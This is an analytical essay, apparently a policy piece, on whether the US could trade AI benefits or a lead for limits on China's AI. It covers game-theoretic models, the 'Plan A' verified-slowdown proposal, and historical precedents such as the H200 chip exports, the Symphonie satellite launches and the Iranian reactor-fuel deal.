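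In one variant of the model, the two sides cannot see each other's research, so the laggard can research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. For some parameter values it does, and the leader, expecting this, never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is a long way off, or accidents are frequent or severe, secret research is not worth the expense and the pact holds without monitoring.

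In another variant, the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share on a fixed schedule. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses even though neither side cheated.

The threat to race also depends on detecting a rival's speedup in time to respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI companies instead of states, each company holds back for fear of setting off a race. If one secretly speeds up, it gains a lead that grows with the time its rival takes to notice, and the rival's response may come too late to matter. Embedding outside evaluators in the companies would shorten that time. Even so, a race remains possible in that model whenever detection takes any time.

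Accident risk may also change with the gap, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model a researching state is equally accident-prone however far ahead or behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model, a laggard in a bitter rivalry cuts corners on safety when it is close to the leader's level, and the shared risk falls if it then catches up. In a milder rivalry, or if the laggard is not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A leader deciding whether to narrow the gap by sharing would therefore need to know how hostile the rivalry is.

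The model also depends heavily on the assumption of a single decisive discovery. If AI improves steadily and nobody ever wins outright, the leader has less to fear from a close race and less reason to share. If the decisive discovery is close, the pact also fails, because the laggard would have little time to enjoy what it received. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can therefore take little comfort from the model, even though they take the danger of a race most seriously.

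### When the leader is the one who needs paying

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a leader that is too far ahead to want an agreement. The paper is about a proposed security device on AI chips that would let one country prove to another how it was using the chips. In an appendix, they examine whether two rival blocs would join and keep an agreement based on such devices.

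They set the value of an equal agreement at 1 for each side, the value of winning an uncontrolled race above 1, and the value of losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A side will prefer the agreement if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by its own chance of winning, is less than 1. In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so a country would stay in the agreement unless breaking it first gave it at least a 74% chance of winning.

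A leader may have odds like that before it signs. Aarne and Petrie say that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With their example figures it would narrowly refuse, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, just above the break-even value of 1. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%.

In that case, they suggest, the laggard could offer concessions to the leader. In the example, the leader needs only another 0.08. The laggard's prospects in a race are worth only 0.27, so it would still gain from an agreement after giving up most of its equal share. For China, the concessions might be a lower compute limit than the United States has or more intrusive inspections.

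The laggard looks so desperate partly because the model assumes that losing to a rival is no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie themselves call unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.4, the race would be worth 0.56 to the laggard and 1.15 to the leader. A deal would still be possible, but the leader would want twice as much and the laggard would have less to spare.

This changes how to read the right-hand end of Stafford and Trager's range, where the leader is too far ahead to share its discoveries. The laggard may still be able to get an agreement there, but it would have to compensate the leader. Proposals that assume the leader will always make the offer leave out this possibility. Aarne and Petrie expect that a lagging state may also prefer to bargain early, using its military and economic strength while it still has some to demand shared access or a limit on how far ahead the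 leader can get.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models the race to superintelligence as a game, disagrees with the view that the front-runner will be the one reluctant to pause. It treats the size of the gap as essential because a front-runner can pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. Which view is right depends on the leader's main concern. A leader that mainly fears losing control of the technology gives up little by pausing when its lead is long, but one that mainly wants to win may see a long lead as a reason not to pause.

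### Whether threats need a shorter lead

A leader could instead use its advantage to threaten the rival. If it could do the rival a certain amount of harm each year, but only until the rival caught up, the same formula would give the lead it needs. The yearly benefit would be replaced by the expected yearly harm, which is the harm multiplied by the chance that the leader would inflict it.

If a permanent concession again costs the rival $10bn a year, an offer worth $100bn a year needs a lead of 2.1 years. A threat of $500bn of harm a year that the rival thinks is 50% likely to be carried out needs a lead of about ten months, while a threat of $100bn a year at the same odds needs four and a half years. Compellence therefore works with a shorter lead than inducement whenever the expected harm is greater than the benefit on offer.

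That is one argument for threats, because a country can usually destroy more than it can give. The leader also loses nothing if the rival complies with a threat, and it keeps the technology that makes up its lead. Goldstein and Salib's threat to throttle trade would need no AI lead.

The record of threats by strong countries against weak ones is a reason for doubt. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, notes that states usually make coercive threats against much weaker opponents, yet often fail. He argues that the weaker country resists to protect its reputation, because it expects that giving in once would bring more demands. According to the publisher's description of Haun's *Coercion, Survival and War*, the United States tried coercion in 23 crises with weaker states between 1918 and 2003 and failed in half of them, most often because its demands threatened the other state's survival.

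Even a large lead is therefore not enough if the demand is too great. Beijing could see Amodei's 2024 proposal that China give up competing in AI as such a demand. Sechser adds in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands raise the risk of war.

China also has nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that having more nuclear weapons than an opponent does not matter when both sides have large forces that would survive an attack. If the same is true of an advantage in AI, the leader could not use its advantage to compel a rival militarily until that advantage let it stop the rival from retaliating. Aarne and Petrie think AI might one day make this possible, for instance through much better missile defence. The lead would have to be long enough to design, build and deploy the new weapons, and would probably have to be longer than the lead needed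 for a modest exchange of benefits.

A longer lead also makes a threat more believable but makes the promise not to punish compliance less believable. Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. The target has to believe both that it will be punished if it refuses and that it will be left alone if it complies. A leader strong enough to punish China at will would find it hard to convince Beijing that it would be safe if it complied. An inducement has a similar problem because a leader that is far ahead can stop supplying the benefit, but the rival then loses only what it was promised and the time it needs to rebuild.

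On balance, a lead of months can win a small or temporary concession but is unlikely to support a credible military threat against a nuclear power. Under the price formula, very large concessions require a lead of ten years or more, and the history of coercion suggests that even overwhelming superiority may not be enough.

A leader can combine threats with benefits. *Goliath's Curse* suggests that a strong country can win over a target that cares about its reputation by adding a side payment or asking for less. But a strong country tends to misjudge how much compensation the other side needs. An American government with a long lead might therefore be able to both threaten China and offer it benefits, and still offer too little.

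## When a delay of a few months is worth a great deal

At $100bn a year, a lead of six to eight months wins only a small or temporary concession. The most serious objection to that result is that the value of a lead depends on what the AI can do, as well as on how long the lead lasts. Six months' use of a system that designs weapons might change the balance of power, whereas a better chatbot would only be a convenience.

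The delay formula can allow for this, because b can be any size. But the prices so far are based on a b that stays constant from year to year, and that may not hold for AI.

### Benefits that grow quickly

Suppose the yearly benefit doubles every four months, as models improve and more people use them. Starting from $100bn a year, half a year's delay would cost the rival $87bn, compared with $49bn if the benefit stayed flat. After two years the benefit would have doubled six times, to $6,400bn a year, and half a year's delay would cost 64 times as much, about $5,500bn. Even if the rival had cut its lag to three months by then, the delay would cost it about 24 times as much as a six-month delay today.

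Nobody has measured how fast the benefits of AI grow. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, but it is based on test scores, and nobody knows what a point is worth to an economy or an army. The benefit could not keep doubling every four months for long, since $6,400bn is roughly a third of China's annual output. If the benefit doubled once a year instead, the delay would be worth four times as much after two years.

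A more valuable delay makes the rival more willing to sign only if the benefit grows faster than the cost of the concession. The cost of a political commitment, for example, might stay the same however good AI became. If it were $50bn a year for two years, its present value would be about $95bn. The rival would refuse that commitment today for a benefit worth $87bn, but would easily accept it two years from now, when the benefit would be worth much more.

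A cap on training is different, because the rival gives up its own AI, which would be gaining value just as fast. In the formulas, growth at a yearly rate g has the same effect as lowering the discount rate from r to r − g. With a four-month doubling, that rate is negative, so the later months of a concession weigh more than the early ones. A rival half a year behind could give up 26% of b for two years if the benefit and the cost both stayed constant, but only about 3% if both doubled every four months, because the cap would hurt it most long after it would have caught up anyway. The leader could avoid this by supplying every new model for as long as the cap lasted, so that the rival's gains grew along with its costs.

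### Six months in a fast takeoff

AI progress may also speed up, in which case the same lag would mean a larger and larger gap in capability. Gan models a "takeoff", a period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. It starts when a model can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when one outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because compute keeps growing and, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with the final model as with the first.

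The table applies Gan's equations to a rival that stays exactly six months behind. Each figure is the distance travelled between the two milestones.

| Months since takeoff began | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −5.8% | 5.8 points |
| 6 | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9 points |
| 12 | 29.4% | 9.9% | 19.5 points |
| 15 | 49.3% | 17.8% | 31.5 points |
| 18 | 100% | 29.4% | 70.6 points |

China stays six months behind the leader throughout, but the capability gap grows twelvefold. At the start, the two countries have similar models. At the end, the leader has AI that surpasses every human scientist, and China is less than a third of the way there. Access to the leader's model would save China six months at either point, but those six months could be worth far more at the end.

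Both the 18 months and the six-month lag come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The index measures capability on Gan's own scale, so a gap twelve times as wide isn't necessarily worth twelve times as much. In Gan's calibration, copying closes about a tenth of the gap each month, which would help the rival a little but is too slow to matter in the last three months. If AI kept improving at the steady pace that Epoch AI has measured since 2024, a six-month lag would always be a gap of about seven points, and the objection would be much weaker.

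### When a short lead decides the outcome

A short delay matters most when the leader can use its lead to end the contest, for instance by disabling the rival's weapons or its AI programme. The rival would then lose any chance of catching up, and perhaps its independence, so it would give up a great deal to prevent this. But the leader would gain most of what the rival lost, so this is also when it has the least reason to trade away its lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader stops sharing when it is far ahead for a similar reason.

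In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and a country that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. A rival certain to lose would therefore gain 1.9 from mutual restraint, and a leader certain to win would lose 0.7. The rival could compensate the leader for that loss, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, and still come out ahead. Their combined payoff is 5.0 under mutual restraint and 3.8 when one side wins. Half of the 1.2 difference comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and half from saved development costs. If winning carried neither that risk nor those costs, the difference would disappear and no payment could leave both countries better off.

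Whether a lead of a few months would be decisive depends on what the country in front can do with it. In one of Gan's runs, the follower secretly resumes work at the start of a three-year pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research moves at only 13% of the leader's pace. When the leader restarts, it still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. So the follower's two years in front would be decisive only if it used them, for example in an attack, before the leader recovered.

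A pact is also harder to keep when a shorter lead is enough to win. Gan considers two countries with equal capability and compute, at the monitoring cost assumed before. If winning takes a 12-month lead, a pact between them can hold for about a year. If it takes only six months, the pact cannot hold even at the start, because neither side would have time to catch the other cheating. Governments that believed a six-month lead was decisive would therefore be the least able to stop a race by agreement, even though they would have the most to fear from one.

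### What the rival gains besides time

A rival that signs may also gain safety, and that gain doesn't depend on how far behind it is. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint. Of this, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, which falls from 40% in a race to 10% under the pact. Gan multiplies that 30-point reduction by a stake of 3, which is 1 for survival plus half of a prize worth 4 for strategic control. The other 0.6 is saved cost, because racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

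This sum doesn't depend on catch-up time, so a country one month behind gains as much as one a year behind. But catch-up time still limits how long the pact can hold.

The safety gain from a pause depends on what happens after it. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish its takeoff somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower's takeoff also runs to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, almost the same as in a race. Someone who doubts that assumption should put much less weight on the 0.9.

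The pact also depends on governments believing that the danger of racing falls within a certain range. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that neither country would pay for the necessary monitoring for more than a few days. At 80%, a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. The threat would become credible only after about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous, and the pact would then hold only until the tenth month.

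American restraint of the kind Amodei proposed in 2026 would therefore be worth something to China even after it had caught up, if Beijing feared losing control of AI.

### Agreeing before either side knows who will win

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group Forethought, makes a case for making deals early that also does not depend on delay. It compares such deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only if they sign it before lightning strikes the house.

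In its example, either the United States or China will win a "decisive strategic advantage" and control 10,000 units of future resources, leaving the other with 1. Both are averse to risk and care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. If each had an even chance of winning, each would be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble. Agreeing to split the resources evenly would give each of them 5,000.

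| Chance that the US would win | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Share of the total left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 100 units | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

By this reasoning, a closing gap makes an agreement to divide power easier to reach. As China catches up, the least it would accept rises only from about 1 unit to 100, while the least America would accept falls from 9,120 to 100, because a country that might lose has much more reason to share. America can also get less in exchange for access to its models as the odds approach even.

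Forethought argues that both sides should therefore sign as soon as they can, even if one is already ahead. If they judge the odds sensibly, today's estimate already includes everything they expect to learn, so the odds are as likely to move in one side's favour as the other's. But a move towards certainty reduces the shared gain by more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. From 80%, an equal chance of moving to 70% or 90% would shrink the average surplus from 84% of the total to 77%. The leader would still have a reason to wait, because its bargaining position improves on average over time. Forethought responds that the country behind could offer it a larger share to sign now.

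The gain from hurrying is smaller than one might expect from the shrinking surplus. If the two sides were sure to sign later and split the remaining surplus evenly, in this example they would together lose about 1.5% of the total by waiting. The better reason to hurry is that one side might win outright in the meantime, or come so close that it no longer wanted to sign.

The argument also holds only if both governments dislike risk and roughly agree on the odds. A government that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the insurance. If each government thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units and there would be no deal.

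Enforcement is the largest difficulty, as Forethought acknowledges. Once a country is confident that it could take nearly everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation will not stop it from breaking its word. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's short version of the argument, points out that stronger parties have often broken their deals in the past.

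Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, each ready to retaliate against small violations, or build a joint enforcement body run by AI systems that neither could take control of. The first option fails if one side can build a decisive technology in secret, and nobody has tested an AI enforcer. The author is unsure whether such a deal could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

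A shorter agreement would be easier to accept. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But if the odds have shifted by the review, the stronger side will dictate the new terms, so the agreement will provide much less insurance. Both sides would also have a reason to race for a strong position just before the deadline.

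Signing too soon is also a risk, because people who do not yet understand what future resources will be worth may give them up for too little. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. Forethought's safeguards include a limit on the share of future resources that anyone can commit and a way to void badly misjudged deals, though the second is hard to combine with a promise meant to bind a superpower.

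### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such a bargain is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a future that the group recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this plan, which the group calls Plan A, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

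In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains the terms. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They cap AI capability and raise the cap at the same rate in both countries. The models are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause AI progress at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on safety.

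The United States is therefore offering to end its lead, a much larger benefit than early access to a model. Alexander says China would accept an enforced tie because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race. By Forethought's figures, even a country that put its chances of winning at 90% would prefer an even split to the gamble.

This depends on China believing that the race has a winner and that it might lose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, doubts that China would believe this. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other technologies. The critic is unsure whether an eight-month lead would bring American dominance, or whether Beijing would recognise the danger if it did. The critic also finds it hard to imagine a rising power accepting one of the most intrusive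 agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect.

One of the plan's authors replied that if China catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal is significantly weaker. The author added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the side falling behind generally has more to gain. That is a fair answer if both sides fear losing. If the gap closed and neither side feared losing, only the fear of catastrophe would give them a reason to keep the deal.

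Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing because it would give Chinese companies access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, and that Washington would probably reject it for the same reason. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Forethought has also criticised Plan A for strengthening China, and a commenter on its critique asked how a deal could instead preserve the present balance of power.

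*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's writers, accepts that a slowdown might fail. It cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. It gives its own estimate of about a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to act.

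The same post argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do with it. It estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-managed ten-year slowdown, in which AI systems help with safety research and developers accept slower, safer methods. The estimate falls to 50% for ten years of crude limits on compute and 20% for no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that a rival should judge a pause by the safety work it makes possible, much as it should judge a delay by what it would miss.

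To protect both sides if the deal collapses, Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could then destroy its own data centres before the other seized them, leaving the two with roughly the same ratio of chips as before. This solves part of the problem Gan describes, that a breakout gets faster every year as compute grows. Chinese laboratories would still keep the algorithms they had learned during the deal, so the United States would resume the race with its old advantage in chips but little of its advantage in knowledge.

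## Three offers made to countries that could build their own

No government has traded AI benefits for limits on a rival's AI. The nearest cases are offers of other technology to countries that could build it themselves. In 2025 and 2026 the United States let American companies sell certain AI chips to China. In the 1970s it launched two satellites for France and West Germany, and in 2009 it backed a plan to supply Iran with fuel for a research reactor. The important facts in each case are what the United States wanted in return, how far the recipient was from making its own version, and what the recipient then did. Catch-up time may explain the recipient's choice, but so may other factors.

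### American AI chips for China

Nvidia has been designing around American export controls since October 2022, when Washington first barred its best chips from China. It made slower chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later Washington tightened the limits to cover them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia later made the H20, a relative of the H100 deliberately slowed down for Chinese customers. Early in 2025 the company was on course to sell more than $8bn of H20s in a single quarter, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Trump đánh thuế Nvidia và AMD 15% để bán chip AI*.

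Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked the companies to pay the country something in return for allowing the exports.

China was slow to buy the H20. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In the following weeks Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 for any government or national security work, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Điện tử Ứng dụng. Nvidia reported about $50m in H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025.

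That December, a few weeks after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump offered a better chip, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* reported that the newer Blackwell generation stayed off limits and that the government's cut rose to 25%. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress a year later that Trump had first demanded 50%, Huang had countered with 15%, and they had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

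The formal rule followed in January 2026. Under it, the Commerce Department would review each licence application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, or use up production capacity that those customers needed. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they had to enter the United States first, where the government collected its 25% as a tariff.

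Between December 2025 and May 2026, American companies and their customers asked to ship 3.4 million chips under the procedure, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* takes these figures from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November. Of the approved chips, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Together, the approved chips had about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

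By May about ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any to them. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his description of a "very small quantity" covered both Hong Kong and the mainland.

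In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. China's state planning commission had to approve each purchase separately. Citing the *Financial Times*, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that regulators wanted most of each company's allowance kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Kessler's figure had included Hong Kong, so most of that stock probably arrived after July.

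On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4bn of them in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That was less than a third of what it had once expected from the weaker H20, and some of the chips it counted as sold may never have left Hong Kong.

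### What Washington asked for

The United States did not offer the chips in return for limits on Chinese AI. American companies owed the 15%, and the 25% was a tariff on goods passing through the United States. The licence conditions limited who could buy the chips and how many, but a Chinese company that took its full allowance could still have trained as large a model as it liked. The case is therefore evidence of how much a rival wants something it cannot yet make, but not of how much restraint it would accept in return.

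Washington did want something else from Beijing, access to rare earths. These metals are used in the magnets of motors, cars and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, the month of the H20 ban, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. When Washington reversed the ban in July, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision was part of the negotiations over rare earths. A broader truce followed that autumn. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the two sides had an understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology curbs while China kept exporting critical minerals. The H200 decision came after those talks, but neither government has published terms linking the two.

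The roles are reversed for minerals, where China leads and the United States would need years to open enough mines and refineries to replace Chinese supply. China's offer has therefore kept its value much better than an offer of chips or models would. American officials complained throughout 2026 that the minerals were arriving more slowly and in smaller volumes than expected, which suggests that China was holding some back, though it could still cite the deal.

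The bargain was under strain by November 2026. After the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented compute on the 16th, Beijing threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027.

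### Why Beijing let in so few

If catch-up time explained the refusal, Huawei would have to be close to making an equivalent chip. Some people in the industry say something like this. Huang, who wanted to sell to China, said export restrictions had spurred Chinese innovation and that China was "nanoseconds behind". James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the H200 had come too late because homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market.

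Chinese companies still wanted the H200, although their government refused it. In October 2026 sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6m yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to a person quoted by CNA. The Chinese import block helped push the price up, but it could not have tripled if customers had thought a Huawei server just as good. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the American rules allow. Huawei expects to match the H100 in 2027, so when Trump made the offer China was one to two years from its own version in quality, and much further away in quantity. Under the delay formula the H200 should have been attractive, as it was to Chinese companies.

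Chinese officials had reasons to distrust the chips. In December 2025, the month of the H200 decision, Nvidia confirmed that it had built location-tracking technology, though the software was optional and Nvidia opposed a bill to make it compulsory. Lutnick had publicly said that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing good reason to see the offer as a trap. Distrust could explain the warning against using the H20 in government work, but it explains the later policy less well, because a government that feared hidden access would be unlikely to have let its leading AI companies train models on H200s.

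Fear of another ban is also an incomplete explanation. Washington had quickly changed its policy on the H20, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block individual chip licences (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). But a buyer keeps the chips it has received, so one that expects a ban should stock up first, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory in 2024, rather than leave 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

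The American conditions reduced the offer but did not stop it. Washington approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for, and the 25% charge either cut Nvidia's margin or raised the price. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had already cleared Washington but lacked Chinese permission. In July *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

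Industrial policy explains the most. *The Information* also reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. So Beijing let American chips in for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, and kept them out of inference, where the gap is smallest. The delay argument would predict this pattern if it is applied to each use separately.

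Buying from the leader can also lengthen the catch-up time. The delay formula leaves this out, but a government protecting its own chipmakers has to account for it. Suppose American chips would bring China a benefit of b a year until Huawei could match them in two years, but buying them would take enough orders from Huawei to delay that by a year. China would then depend on American supply for a third year. At a 5% discount rate, the two years of benefit are worth 1.9b today and the lost year of independence is worth 0.88 times its undiscounted value, so China should refuse if a year of independence is worth more than about 2.2b.

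The calculation changes if China rations the chips. If chips for training alone brought half the benefit and set Huawei back by only two months, independence would have to be worth more than six times b before China should refuse them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government might admit a few tens of thousands of chips and leave hundreds of thousands in a warehouse. Chips are an unusual offer because buying them takes revenue from domestic chipmakers, whereas using a foreign AI model does less to reduce a domestic laboratory's funding, although it does take some of its customers.

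Washington may repeat the offer with better chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that Trump had raised the possibility of selling Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. If Huawei's late-2028 chip arrives on schedule, the offer would come just as China was starting to make equivalent chips, and it would be valuable mainly for the number of chips it added.

### A launch for the Symphonie satellites

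France and West Germany, with a small contribution from Belgium, began work on two Symphonie communications satellites in June 1967. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, a memorandum written while the satellites were still being designed, describes the plan to place them over the Atlantic to serve Europe, Africa, the Near East and the Americas. The CIA was partly interested in what the two governments wanted from Intelsat, the American-led organisation that ran the first international satellite network.

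They had some cause for complaint. The United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but 92% of Intelsat's spending had gone to the United States by 1972. Washington knew that Europeans resented its monopoly. It also worried that American companies might help other countries set up competing systems, and in 1965 President Johnson approved a policy restricting such help.

The two governments meant to launch Symphonie on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were building together. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and after its last flight failed in November 1971 they had to ask the Americans. NASA launched the satellites from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. Its contract limited Symphonie to experimental and humanitarian purposes, which ended the hope of a competitor to Intelsat, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

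Europe's next rocket, Ariane, first flew on 24 December 1979, so the American launch gave France and West Germany their satellites five years sooner than a European one could have. They accepted the terms with good reason, since refusing meant waiting for Ariane and the condition applied only to the satellites that NASA launched. It did not limit what Europe could build for itself.

Hubert Curien, who led the French space agency and later served as France's research minister, said that Symphonie helped lead to the decision to create Ariane, so that Europe would no longer have to rely on others to reach orbit. He is quoted in *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, a company history from Airbus, which inherited the businesses that built the satellites and much of the rocket.

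The dates complicate his account. European ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, almost a year and a half before NASA launched the first Symphonie. They had only the American policy and the negotiations over it to go on, so the restriction could have influenced them only if they expected it. Europe had also wanted its own rocket before the dispute. The Europa project dates from the early 1960s, and France launched a satellite into orbit on its own small rocket in November 1965, about two months after Johnson approved the policy.

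Bargaining among European governments also mattered. The 1973 decision was a package in which France got the rocket and agreed to pay more than 60% of its cost, West Germany got a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain got a maritime satellite. Without the American condition, France would probably still have wanted Ariane, but it might have found its partners less willing to help pay, though documents can't establish how much less.

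The United States protected Intelsat from Symphonie for the life of the two satellites, about nine years each, but gained very little after that. In June 1983 an Ariane rocket launched the first of Europe's own series of working communications satellites, and in May 1984 another Ariane launched a satellite for an American company. By using its lead to keep Europe out of the market, the United States had given a customer a further reason to compete with it in rockets as well as satellites.

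### Reactor fuel for Tehran

The Tehran Research Reactor makes isotopes for diagnosing and treating patients. The United States supplied it in the 1960s. It runs on uranium enriched to just under 20%, so about a fifth of the uranium is the kind that splits easily. In June 2009, as the reactor's last load of fuel from Argentina ran down, Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help in buying more.

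Iran was enriching uranium to about 3.5% at its own plant in Natanz, in defiance of the United Nations Security Council, and had accumulated more than a tonne of it. If enriched further, that would be roughly enough for one bomb. The American government saw a chance to reduce the stock. After talks in Vienna that October, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed a draft agreement. Iran would send 1,200kg, about three-quarters of its stock, out of the country in one shipment by the end of the year. Russia would enrich the uranium to the required level, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would get the fuel about a year later. France, Russia and the United States accepted the draft within days.

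The proposed concession was more limited than it looked, because Iran could have kept enriching and, at the rate Natanz was working, would have replaced the shipment in about a year. The other governments were offering fuel in exchange for a period in which Iran would have too little material for a bomb. Both sides would have gained from that delay.

Iran asked to change the draft without accepting or rejecting it. It wanted to exchange the uranium for finished fuel at the same moment and on Iranian territory, and in December its foreign minister suggested starting with 400kg on the island of Kish. The other governments refused, because a swap in stages would have left most of the stock in Iran. On 7 February 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad ordered his engineers to enrich uranium to 20%, and they began two days later.

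Iran could easily enrich the uranium, because it had the centrifuges and only needed to run already enriched uranium through them again. Making the fuel was harder, and Iran had never done it for this reactor. In February 2012 it announced that it had loaded its first domestically made fuel rod. Under the ElBaradei draft, foreign fuel would have arrived around the end of 2010, so accepting the offer would have saved Iran a little over a year.

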